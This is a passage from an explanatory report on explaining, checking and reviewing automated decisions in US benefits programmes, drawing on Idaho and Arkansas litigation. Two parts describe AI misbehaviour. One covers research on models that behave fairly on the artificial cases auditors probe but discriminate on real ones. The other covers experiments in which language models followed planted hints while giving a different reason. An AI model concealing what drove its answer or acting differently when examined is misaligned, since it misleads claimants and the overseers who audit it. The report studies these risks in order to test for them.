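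With two documents missing, any mismatch under $600 would have avoided the flag. With the mismatch at $700, one missing document instead of two would also have avoided it, since 2 + 7 = 9. Which change is smaller depends on how *c* weighs a document against $100. If *c* measures the claimant's effort, uploading a document will usually be the smaller change. The agency can avoid choosing between them by telling Denise about both.

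A counterfactual is easier to check than a Shapley value because anyone with access to the system can run the altered case, even if they cannot see inside the model. But *A* must be chosen carefully, since without limits the software might suggest a change Denise cannot make, such as being ten years younger. She also cannot change what she earned in May. It would be more useful to tell her that the agency compared two different months, and that a correct comparison might bring the mismatch below $600.

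### Why an explained score does not justify a denial

Suppose the agency denied Denise's SNAP application and wrote, "Your score was 11 because two documents were missing and your income records differed by $700." The sentence would faithfully explain the score, but it would not give a legal ground for the denial.

SNAP sets no limit on the difference between two income records. It does limit income, but even the higher figure, $1,240, is below the usual gross income limit for a single person, about $1,730 a month when she applies. A missing document can justify a denial only if the agency needed it, asked for it and gave her time to send it, but the formula counts missing documents before anyone has asked for them.

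*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny, 2025) argues that attribution shows which inputs influenced a result but not whether the law allows them to. The same is true of simple models, since a formula everyone can read may still use factors with no basis in law.

The agency therefore needs one explanation for the flag and another for the decision. The score explains why a worker looked more closely at Denise's case. If the worker then finds that her income is over the limit, the denial must be based on that income and that limit. If the worker finds nothing wrong, the flag should have no further effect.

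### How attribution methods disagree about one case

Attribution has no single right answer, even as an explanation of the score. The five rows below all describe Denise's case, and the arithmetic in each is correct.

| What the method measures | Documents | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Score, compared with the average case | 3 | 5 |
| The same, but estimating each unknown factor from the known one | 2 | 6 |
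| Score, compared with the average flagged case (3 documents, $500) | −2 | 2 |
| The flag (1 if flagged, 0 if not), compared with the average case | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect on the score of a typical difference between cases (1 document, $150) | 2 | 1.5 |

The second row assumes that people with two missing documents have a $300 mismatch on average, and that people with a $700 mismatch are missing two documents on average. In the third row, missing documents count in Denise's favour because flagged cases usually have more of them. The fourth row divides the credit equally between the two factors because neither alone would have raised an average case to 10.

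A notice that names only the "main reason" would cite the income mismatch if it used the first row and the missing documents if it used the last. The last row is close to what LIME reports under some settings. LIME is a popular method that fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case.

Real models produce similar conflicts. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk category from seven factors. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked these factors in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on loan data with 20 factors.

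The same researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen explanations of the same decision conflict. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial, in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86 percent of the responses, practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

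*XALIGN* (2026) still finds such conflicts in a case study on loan data. LIME and one Shapley method attributed negative effects to several middle and older age groups, while a second Shapley method found little effect for those groups. All three methods agreed about the youngest borrowers.

Sarpong and Commey advise against calling such a conflict an error before checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same reference and group the factors in the same way. By that test, the rows in Denise's table don't contradict each other, because each is the answer to a different question. But Denise gets only one letter, so the agency has to choose the question in advance and record its choice. Otherwise it could pick whichever answer looks best. For a flag, the counterfactual is usually the better choice because it deals directly with what put her over the threshold.

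#### Choices made before the model runs

The way a system prepares its data can also change the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) showed this for SHAP, the most widely used family of Shapley methods. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured the effect. Patel trained a model to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then replaced exact ages with age bands without changing the model.

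The banding changed the prediction for at most 5.8 percent of the 120 people in the test. Yet depending on the bands, 45 to 94 percent kept the same prediction but had a large change in the SHAP contribution of age. The change exceeded SHAP's normal variation between runs in all six versions of the banding. With LIME, the change exceeded the normal variation in only two versions, partly because LIME's results varied more from run to run.

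The order of the factors barely changed, and the top three were typically the same with and without banding. An agency can therefore trust a stable list of leading factors more than the exact points assigned to each. Patel's result comes from one dataset and one banded factor. Banding also changed the information the model received, so the result does not establish a fault in the explanation method.

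A vendor could also manipulate the explanations. LIME and some SHAP methods test a model on artificial cases, many of them unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a model discriminated on realistic cases but not on the artificial ones, so the explanations looked harmless. An agency that suspects discrimination should compare outcomes for different groups rather than rely on an attribution chart.

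### Do a language model's reasons match what drove its answer?

A language model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, a practice known as chain of thought. The result reads like a rule trace, but unlike a rule trace, it is not guaranteed to include everything the answer depends on.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation is true to its decision by adding a hint, such as a suggested answer, to the question. They then check whether the model's answer changes and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several such experiments, including one from 2025 in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. In a benefits office, the hint could be a caseworker's note that Denise is "probably working off the books". A model could recommend denial because of the note but give a missing document as its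 reason.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four other tests, which an earlier team devised:

- **Early answer.** Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- **Inserted mistake.** Put an error into the reasoning. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should often change.
- **Paraphrase.** Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
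- **Filler.** Replace the reasoning with meaningless text. If the answer survives, the model did not need the reasoning.

Results on the faithfulness of written reasoning depend heavily on the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason at length were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. The studies in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* suggest that written reasoning also tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. On easier problems, a model may reach its answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

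That is a concern for benefits work, where many cases are easy. Comparing 75 hours with 80 takes a capable model almost no reasoning, so the text it writes about the comparison may have had little to do with the result. Most of these experiments used test questions rather than benefit files, so an agency cannot use them to estimate how often its own system would give an unfaithful reason, but they do show that the agency has to measure this itself.

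The risk is greater when the language model did not make the decision. If a separate model produces a score of 11 and a chatbot is given only that score and Denise's file, the chatbot has no information about how the first model reached the score. Its explanation would be a guess, even if it happened to be right.

### Pasquale and Malgieri's case against generated reasons

Law professors Frank Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri examine this arrangement in disability benefits. The US Social Security Administration uses software that searches applications for the names of very severe diseases and moves those claims to the front of the queue. Faster decisions would help many people. Of about 1.04 million claims from one year, the agency initially approved 36 percent and eventually approved 59 percent, so more than 200,000 people probably waited longer than they should have.

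*Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) describes a hypothetical, more ambitious system that scores the wording of a whole claim. A claimant might need 100 points to qualify. She could lose 50 points for a record that she can walk, but only 25 for a record that she needs a walker and can go no further than 300 feet. Machine learning would keep adding such exceptions until nobody could explain a claim's total. An agency might then use a language model to write an opinion that fits the score.

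They argue that this would violate due process. The generated opinion could contain invented facts or bias, but their main objection would apply even if it contained neither. An agency owes the claimant the grounds on which it decided, and text written afterwards to fit a score cannot provide them. They call such explanations "misleading post hoc constructs". They also point out that a judge who has to write out the argument may discover that it does not work and change the decision, an opportunity that automatic drafting removes.

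They conclude that automation should never deny a claim that has passed a low threshold of plausibility. They would let a scoring system grant a small share of urgent claims without individual reasons, provided the agency audits the system and publishes a general account of how it works. Treating grants and denials differently is sensible, although a mistaken grant can also harm the claimant if the agency later demands the money back.

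Part of their argument relies on the claim that language models only predict the next word and cannot apply law to facts. Models have improved so much since 2024 that this claim is now weak support. The objection to reasons written after the fact does not depend on that claim, because a more capable model would only write a more convincing account of a decision it had not made.

#### Drafting from a verified trace

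The objection is much weaker when the reasons exist before the language model starts writing. Suppose a rules engine decides Denise's Medicaid case and saves its trace. The language model receives only the relevant lines of the trace and turns them into plain sentences. A separate program then compares every number, date and document in the draft with the trace. If anything does not match, the system discards the draft and inserts the facts into a fixed sentence instead.

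For Denise, the program would require the draft to include the figures 60, 15, 75 and 80. It would reject a draft that gave an unreturned timesheet as the reason for the denial, because the trace lists the timesheet as a source. It might miss a sentence such as "Volunteering does not count", which is false but contains no number to check. Someone should therefore read a sample of the drafts, and an agency whose denials follow a few common patterns may do better to use only fixed sentences.

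This method cannot fix a denial that rests on a risk score. The trace of Denise's score contains two missing documents and a $700 mismatch, so even a perfect draft would have no legal ground to state.

### Checking a stated reason against the law

Sunny's framework, from a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, tests whether the reason in a notice is consistent with the eligibility rules of CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. It is meant for outside lawyers or auditors who have the notice but no access to the agency's software.

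The framework first uses a language model to translate the notice and clauses of the state's policy manual into logical rules. For example, "your income was too high" becomes "if gross income is above the limit, the applicant is not eligible". A program called a solver then checks whether the notice's reason, the facts of the case and the policy rules on the same subject can all be true at once. If the household's income was below the limit, these statements conflict, and the solver identifies the rule that the notice got wrong.

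Sunny tested the framework on 43 public hearing decisions about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The explanations came from county notices, which stood in for the output of an AI system. The solver agreed with the judge in 42 of the 43 cases.

The framework was less reliable at naming the rule at fault. Sunny reports F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of named violations that were correct with the share of real violations that the framework found. Sunny explains that the framework sometimes named a closely related clause instead, but a claimant who relies on that clause in an appeal may still argue the wrong point.

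The result of 42 out of 43 is also weaker than it looks. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 88 percent. The solver also worked from facts in the hearing decisions, which included information that had already come out on appeal. An agency checking a notice before sending it would have only its own records, which may be wrong. In a case that Sunny reprints, Los Angeles County ended a woman's benefits for not completing a report, then conceded at the hearing that she had sent it on time. With the county's original record, the framework could have found nothing wrong with that reason.

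Some of the encoded rules are also faulty. One makes an applicant eligible if she lives in the county where she applies, and another if she is 60 or older, although neither is enough to qualify. A worked example also contradicts the method by marking a notice as legally insufficient for citing excess income when the household's income was above the threshold. The thesis says elsewhere that such a notice should pass.

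The framework's most serious limitation, which Sunny acknowledges, is that it assumes the stated reason is the real one. If a model rejected Denise because of her postcode and the notice gave a lawful reason that fitted her file, the notice would pass. The framework can help an agency catch unlawful reasons, but catching unfaithful ones requires a separate test.

### Checks a buyer can demand

A vendor can call a system "explainable" if it uses any of these methods. An agency should ask for test results on its own past cases rather than rely on that label.

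The most useful test is to change the fact in the stated reason and run the case again. *Position* (2026) describes a version for language models, in which the tester alters the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If the reason given in Denise's notice is her 15 volunteer hours, changing them to 25 should produce a pass. If her flag came from the $700 mismatch, changing it to $590 should lower her score to 9.9 and remove the flag. The tester should also change facts that are not part of the stated reason, such as her name or the order of her documents, and check that the result stays the same.

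When a decision has more than one sufficient reason, as A.V.'s did in Florida, the tester has to change all the stated facts together. If the agency tests 200 denials this way and the outcome changes in 184, the pass rate is 92 percent, and staff should examine the other 16 by hand. A rules engine should reach 100 percent. For other systems, the contract should set the pass mark before testing begins.

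Other checks look for particular faults:

| Check | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recalculate old decisions from the saved facts and rules | Any result differs from the original |
| Planted note | Add "probably ineligible" to files that a language model reads | The outcome changes but the stated reason omits the note |
| Repeated runs | Explain the same case 20 times | The leading reason keeps changing |
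| Scrambled model | Replace the model's learned values with random ones | The explanations stay almost the same |
| Legal ground | Match every reason the system can print to a programme rule | A reason for denial has no rule behind it |

For an attribution method, the vendor should also state in writing which output the method explains, what reference case it uses and how it groups the factors. Without these details, the agency cannot reproduce a factor's contribution or defend it at a hearing. The three items come from a ten-point checklist that Sarpong and Commey wrote for researchers.

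The agency or an independent tester should run the checks on cases the vendor has not seen. They should repeat them after every update, because a new language model or a different set of age bands can change the reasons claimants receive even if most decisions stay the same.

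## Giving the claimant what an appeal needs

Testing a system on 200 old denials shows an agency how the system behaves overall, but a claimant who appeals has one denial to dispute. At first she knows only what is in her notice. The rest of what she needs, such as the document the software read or the version of the formula that cut her care hours, is on the agency's computers. If the system did not save it when it made the decision, neither side can produce it at the hearing.

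### The decision record

A decision record is the saved history of one case, from the facts the system used to what staff did with the result. Each stage of an appeal draws on a different part of it. To overturn her Medicaid denial, Denise would need the following:

| Stage | What the record must supply | Denise's case |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to appeal | Every fact used, with its source | 15 volunteer hours, read from a photograph |
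| Preparing the case | The original documents, and the version of the rules and model in use that day | The photograph, and the 80-hour test as it then stood |
| The hearing | Each output, and what staff saw and did | 15, then 75, then "not met"; a caseworker confirmed it after eight seconds |
| Correcting the decision | A way to rerun the case with a fact changed | 25 instead of 15 gives 85, a pass |
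| Finding other victims | A search for the same source and model version | Every timesheet from the pantry that this version read |

The system has to save the model's output even if the agency still has the model, because a language model can give different answers on different runs and vendors retire old versions. If a second reading produces 25, the agency can't tell from that what the first one produced.

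A rerun of the decision should change only the disputed fact and use the rules from the date of the original decision. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the correction or a later software update changed the result. The rerun is a counterfactual in which the claimant chooses the change. If an agency can run it in a minute, it can do so before the hearing and concede the cases it would lose.

The entry for the caseworker should include the screen as she saw it. If the screen showed only "not met" and she confirmed that result after eight seconds, the hearing official has little reason to treat her approval as a second opinion. The agency also has to keep all these records until the appeal and any court case are over.

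### Idaho's formula for care budgets

*K.W. v. Armstrong*, which began in January 2012, shows what happens when most of that record is missing or secret. The plaintiffs are adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for institutional care but live at home or in the community with support from Medicaid. Every year Idaho sets a budget that limits the cost of each person's support.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the calculation. An assessor visits the person, talks to a guardian or relative, and ticks boxes on a form of about six pages. For toileting, the options run from "independent" to "total support". Software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts a dollar amount for each answer. For the plaintiff K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation,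 and adjusted the total for her other answers in the same way.

In July 2011 the state changed the starting sum, the factors and their weights, and many budgets fell, according to the legal research site Midpage. The notices gave the new total without explaining why it was lower. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the plaintiffs alleged cuts of as much as 40 percent, and that the state considered the formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it.

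Both sides then agreed to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Preliminary Injunction* of March 2012, which restored the plaintiffs' earlier services and let any participant get their case file, their past assessments and the spreadsheet that had produced their budget. The order also listed seven dated versions of the budget tool and the data behind it. Members of the public could get the tool, but not anyone's personal file. The state had to provide working electronic copies, so a lawyer could change one answer and see the effect on the total. An agency could use this list to specify its own decision record, after adding a log of what staff saw and did.

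#### The 2015 ruling on the notices

Idaho argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget did not trigger the right to notice and a hearing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). According to Willamette Law Online's summary, the court reasoned that a lower budget meant fewer covered services, so the state had to give its reasons. The reasons also had to be detailed enough for the person to "prepare a responsive defense". Judge Richard Clifton dissented in part because he thought the court should also have decided whether the state's revised notice was good enough, Courthouse News reported.

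In 2016 the district court rejected a third, revised version, in which an assessor could tick a box for changes she had "observed or verified". An assessor who relied entirely on somebody else's comments could tick that box without explaining anything. The court suggested separate boxes for observed and verified changes, with a compulsory explanation whenever the assessor had verified a change without observing it herself.

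#### The defects found in 2016

The district court also examined the tool. Idaho had started with records for 3,512 participants and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds of others had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody, and one gave a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, or 21 percent of the original set. (The court put the unused share at 66 percent, apparently leaving out the 1,300 discarded records.) The area around Caldwell was underrepresented, probably because of a change in record-keeping there.

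The state replied that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample. The court reasoned that even if this was true, so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found. The state also showed that the average participant spent less than their budget, but that doesn't help someone whose budget is too small. The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little.

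Staff knew the tool needed an annual recalculation but had not done one, and they had never counted how many people received too little. A program manager testified that the state had always meant to test the tool, but had stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit. The court held that a tool this unreliable violated due process, and ordered a plan to improve it and test it regularly.

#### An appeal few participants could manage

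Idaho's appeals process was poorly suited to catching the tool's mistakes. A program manager reviewed the file first and could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the statute nor any regulation defined. She did not tell people why she had turned them down. A hearing officer could later send a disputed care plan back for review but could not change the budget.

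Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for participants, described hours of gathering documents and preparing witnesses for hearings that took two to four hours. None of her clients could have done it alone. About 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state paid no one specifically to help with appeals. The court ordered Idaho to get a commitment from a competent helper before confirming a cut. The state now trains and pays people for this work, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

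Participants also could not use the main evidence, a copyrighted booklet of about 20 pages in which assessors scored them. Assessors copied the scores onto worksheets by hand and added them up, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let participants look at particular questions but barred the booklet from hearings, and it never explained how anyone could prove a scoring mistake without it. The court ordered the state to give participants access to the parts they needed for an appeal.

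#### The vendor's secret manual

In January 2017, the court approved a settlement under which Idaho would replace the tool, ideally within two years. The state chose the Supports Intensity Scale, published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). In 2023, 20 states and the District of Columbia were using it, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023).

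The notice Idaho proposed to send with the new tool was far better than the 2011 version. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) lists the notice's contents, which included the person's rating on every item, the scoring key, the services the state expected someone at that level to use, and the price of each. The notice did not include the assessors' manual for conducting the interview and rating the answers. Without the manual, a participant who saw that the assessor had given her a 2 would struggle to show that the assessor had asked the question wrongly.

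The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted anyone whose budget fell to be able to get the manual on request after signing a copyright acknowledgment. AAIDD would not let participants have it "under any circumstances", although it sold the manual on its public website. In August 2023 Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that an unconditional ban "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) describes two alternatives she allowed. The state could agree with AAIDD on conditional disclosure when a participant had concerns about how an assessor had done the work, or the parties could provide independent assessors with access to the manual.

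#### The position now

Neither happened. The court confirmed its ruling in early 2024, AAIDD stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to look for another tool. In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out the settlement and reports to the judge.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. The judge blamed the state for deciding on its own to delay the new tool, but not for choosing it. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three tools, and apparently nobody had foreseen a dispute over the manual. The state could have avoided years of delay by asking about the manual before it chose a tool.

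By January 2026 Idaho was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), and was still looking for a replacement. Under the settlement, participants can keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011. Their care providers have less protection, and legislators cut payments for supported living by $21.8 million for the year starting July 2026, as Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reported, partly because a 2022 pay rise had been meant for services under the tool that never came into use.

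### Arkansas's coding errors

Idaho's formula rested on bad data, and in Arkansas the software also failed to carry out the state's formula correctly. Until 2016, nurses there assessed disabled people and used their own judgement to set weekly hours of home care. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their assessment answers and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

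Kevin De Liban and his clients sued, which forced the state's witnesses to explain individual results. The case revealed that the vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes-related problems. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, in most cases too few. State officials had believed the system was working properly.

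The algorithm lost in court because of how the state adopted it, not because of these errors. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against it because the state had probably adopted it without proper public notice and comment. A trial judge struck it down on similar grounds in 2018. Following the correct rulemaking procedure would not have fixed the coding errors.

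### Why one explanation cannot expose a bad formula

K.C.'s budget sheet recorded a deduction of $3,190.68 for her age. That explanation was faithful, since the software did subtract that amount, but she could not tell from it whether the amount was right. Facts about K.C. could not settle that question, because the answer depended on the 733 records behind the tool.

The same limit applies to a notice that lists only the facts that affected the decision. A person in Arkansas whose diagnosis the software ignored would not find the diagnosis on the list, and could easily assume that the rules gave it no weight. An agency can make such omissions easier to notice by also listing the recorded facts that had no effect: "We recorded that you have cerebral palsy. This did not change your hours." Someone who knows the programme may then realise that the diagnosis should have changed the hours.

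Finding a bad formula usually requires comparing many cases or having an expert recalculate results from the published method. A hearing official sees one case at a time and may have no power over the software. The agency therefore needs a named person who receives every appeal that points to a fault in the system, can search for other claimants with the same problem, and can stop further denials while programmers fix the fault. Without that person, the agency may correct decisions only for claimants who appeal and keep making the same mistake for everyone else.

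### Trade secrecy and gaming

Vendors have a commercial interest in secrecy. The publisher of Idaho's scoring booklet told the court that copying would cost it a lot of money. It also worried about "teaching to the test", since some people may exaggerate their needs if they know that "total support" scores higher than "assistance".

This second problem is more serious for some facts than for others. Denise gains nothing by learning that the limit is 80 hours, which is public law, because she still has to prove her hours. An answer about how often someone needs help is easier to adjust. But the Idaho plaintiffs asked for the manual only after the assessment, too late to prepare for that interview. They might remember it at the next year's assessment, but an assessor can check answers against medical records and her own observations. Fraud scores are the hardest case, since a published threshold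 could help someone stay just below it. The agency can withhold the threshold from a claimant whose denial rests on other grounds, and give it to the hearing official if the score is in dispute.

The Idaho court weighed secrecy with the *Mathews* test and found that the risk of a wrongful cut mattered more than the publisher's possible losses. It also pointed to ways of reducing those losses, and agencies have a few others:

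| Remedy | How it protects the vendor | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protective order | Limits the use of the material to one case | Needs somebody with power to enforce it |
| Relevant extracts only | Keeps the rest of a manual private | The agency may choose the wrong pages |
| Expert access under a confidentiality agreement | Keeps code and manuals away from the public | Someone has to find and pay the expert |
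| Contract terms | Settles in advance what the agency may disclose | Comes too late for a tool already in use |

Contract terms are the best of these options for a new system, because the vendor still wants the sale. A suitable clause might read: "The agency may give any claimant who appeals, her representative and the hearing official all documents, scoring keys, manuals and calculations that bear on her case. This right continues after the contract ends." If the vendor refuses to sign, the agency learns before it spends any money that it may not be able to give claimants this material.

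Giving experts access to the code suits a challenge to the formula, since few claimants could read the code themselves. It is a poor substitute for giving the claimant her own papers, because only she and the people around her would know if the assessor visited on a day when she was unusually well.

### What a mistake costs while the appeal runs

Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, has a rare form of inflammatory arthritis and takes eight medications a day. After losing her private insurance, she applied for Medicaid in August 2025. The state denied her application in September and didn't approve her until January, as NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* reported in July 2026. While she waited, she paid hundreds of dollars for medicines, looked for discount coupons, and arranged with her doctor to have fewer appointments.

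She qualified through Freedom to Work, a programme for disabled people with jobs. According to her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, the computer system did not identify her as disabled, although the state already had the information. It therefore used the wrong income formula and found that she earned too much. When Noon phoned, the staff knew nothing about the programme. She told reporters that she had often wanted to give up, and few claimants have a banker's experience with paperwork or a lawyer to help.

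Michigan said it knew of no widespread fault, and Deloitte, which runs the system, said it had found no anomalies "causing routine denials". One case does not prove them wrong, but Kolosova's organisation gets two or three calls a month about refusals from the same programme, and she had been unable to get a meeting with officials to find out what had gone wrong. Noon's appeal corrected her case, but nobody outside the state learned the cause from it.

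KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* describes a fault that did lead to a general change. The system had been enrolling some disabled people in a plan that covers only family planning and sexual health. Since January 2025 it has had to consider every other kind of coverage first. Michigan made the change after mental health providers complained about a pattern among their patients, though the state says it was not correcting a system error.

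### Keeping benefits during an appeal

Noon was a new applicant, so she had no coverage for the state to continue. Someone who already receives Medicaid or SNAP can generally keep it during an appeal if they file in time, so most of the burden of waiting falls on the agency instead of the claimant.

The right to keep benefits during an appeal does little good if the software ends them anyway. A Florida woman appealed before her coverage was due to end on April 30, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Florida’s Deloitte-run computer system cut off new moms entitled to Medicaid*. On May 1 her new doctor's office told her she had no insurance, and so did the pharmacy where she went for medicines for pain, depression and addiction. The account comes from an organisation that has sued the state, but any agency can prevent this failure by setting up its software to cancel the scheduled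 closure when a claimant appeals on time, and to alert staff if the closure still goes ahead.

If claimants keep receiving benefits during an appeal and then lose, states may try to recover the cost of their Medicaid services or SNAP benefits. An agency should let people decline continued benefits without giving up the appeal.

When a claimant wins an appeal, the software has to correct past benefits as well as future ones. Federal rules require Medicaid agencies to make corrective payments back to the date of the wrong decision. This gives new applicants a reason to appeal as well as apply again. The Florida Health Justice Project warns that adults in Florida who do not appeal a wrongful denial cannot get their medical costs from that period reimbursed. If Denise only reapplied, she could be insured within weeks but still owe the bills from that period.

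### How many people appeal, and what reversals measure

Few claimants appeal. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare coverage to older and disabled people. In 2023 these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and 81.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

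Appeals were even rarer in Florida's Medicaid programme, where nearly half of the hearing requests led to some change. Even if all 11,134 requests had come from the 497,918 people cut off over income, only 2.2 percent of that group would have appealed.

The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that are changed on appeal, is not the share of all denials that are wrong. Consider two offices that each deny 10,000 claims:

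| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 200 | 200 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 50 | 50 |
| Reversal rate, if every appeal is decided correctly | 80% | 80% |
| True error rate | 10% | 50% |

Office B makes five times as many mistakes, but its claimants are much less likely to appeal them, perhaps because its notices are worse, so the two offices have identical appeal figures.

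If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *r* is the reversal rate, the true error rate *e* can lie anywhere in this range:

a × r ≤ e ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

The lower limit assumes that every denial without an appeal was right, and the upper limit assumes that every one was wrong. For Medicare Advantage in 2023, the range runs from about 10 to 98 percent of denials, which is too wide to be useful. Even this range assumes that appeals always reach the right result and that a reversal always means the first decision was a mistake. Some claimants win with a doctor's letter that the first decision-maker never had. An agency should record why it reversed each decision, to separate new evidence from misread documents and faulty rules.

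Idaho's figures show how far apart the two rates can be. Before the state abolished staff reconsideration of the tool's budgets, staff raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed. Department staff estimated that only 10 to 15 percent of all participants had too little. Both figures may be roughly right, since people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask for a review. To find out, Idaho would have had to check a random sample of unchallenged budgets.

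## Deciding which decisions a person must review, and when

Few claimants appeal, so an official who reviews only appeals will never see most of a system's mistakes. An agency can also have someone review cases earlier, or review cases nobody has complained about. This choice determines which errors a reviewer can notice, and whether the reviewer can notice them before the claimant loses money or care.

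### Five places for a reviewer

Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims a month. Without human review, its software would approve 7,000 claims, 210 of them wrongly, and deny 3,000, 600 of them wrongly. Suppose also that 8 percent of the people wrongly denied and 2 percent of those correctly denied ask for a review.

| Who looks at what | Files a person opens | Wrong denials within reach | Wrong approvals within reach | When |
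|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every case | 10,000 | 600 | 210 | Before the decision |
| A person reviews every denial | 3,000 | 600 | 0 | Before the decision |
| A person reviews on request | 96 | 48 | 0 | After the decision |
| A person reviews a random 2 percent | 200 | About 12 | About 4 | Usually after |
| Software approves clear cases, people decide the rest | 3,000 | 600 | 0 | Before the decision |

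These are upper limits, since a reviewer can open a file and still miss the error.

One option is for a person to review every case. In SNAP, a public employee is officially supposed to decide each application, and Canada requires review of every case at its two highest impact levels. This leaves nobody out, but only one file in twelve contains an error, compared with one in five among the denials. Reviewers therefore spend most of their time confirming correct results while eligible people wait. Ho and colleagues report that 20 states met SNAP's 30-day limit less than 80 percent of the time in 2023. Alaska met it 39 percent of the time, with 142 people processing applications when it needed nearly 200.

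An agency can require a person to review **every denial before it goes out**. Reviewers then open less than a third as many files as they would if they reviewed every decision, and can still reach everyone whom the software would wrongly refuse. Several state health insurance laws and a Medicare pilot called WISeR work this way. This rule misses people whom the software overpays, who may later be told to repay the money. It can also miss losses that the agency doesn't count as denials, such as an award that is too small or a case closed for a missing letter, like Denise's SNAP application. An agency that chooses this rule should make it cover those losses too.

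An agency can have a person review decisions **only on request**, which British data protection law now allows for most automated decisions that use no sensitive data. Review then costs little because so few people ask for it. In the example, it misses 552 of the 600 people wrongly denied, including those who don't understand the notice and those who give up.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions helps very few claimants directly, but it gives the agency an error rate for all its decisions, which appeals cannot provide. States already check a random sample of SNAP households every month, and federal staff recheck about half of those cases, according to the State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)*. This sample includes only households that receive SNAP, so it misses anyone the state wrongly turned away. A separate federal measure covers denials, but it does not affect how much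 a state must pay towards benefits.

**Software can approve cases automatically and leave denials to people.** Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico do something close to this with the reports that SNAP households file between renewals. USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) describes software that processes a report automatically if nothing has changed, and sends reports that are incomplete or show changes to a worker. The worker decides without seeing a proposed denial, which leaves less room for automation bias. But deciding a case from scratch takes longer than confirming a result, and everyone with unusual paperwork goes into the slower queue. If the software often fails to read handwriting or Spanish, the agency should check who is in that queue.

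Most benefits offices would do best to combine these approaches. Software can approve clear cases, a person can decide every denial, cut or debt before it takes effect, and the office can check a random sample of both kinds of decision. Claimants still need a way to appeal, because reviewers also make mistakes.

### Review that came after the harm

#### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency did not have a person review fraud decisions until the claimant appealed. Between 2013 and 2015 it used a $47 million system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to find fraud. The system treated any discrepancy in a claimant's data, however minor, as fraud and gave the person 10 days to respond, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

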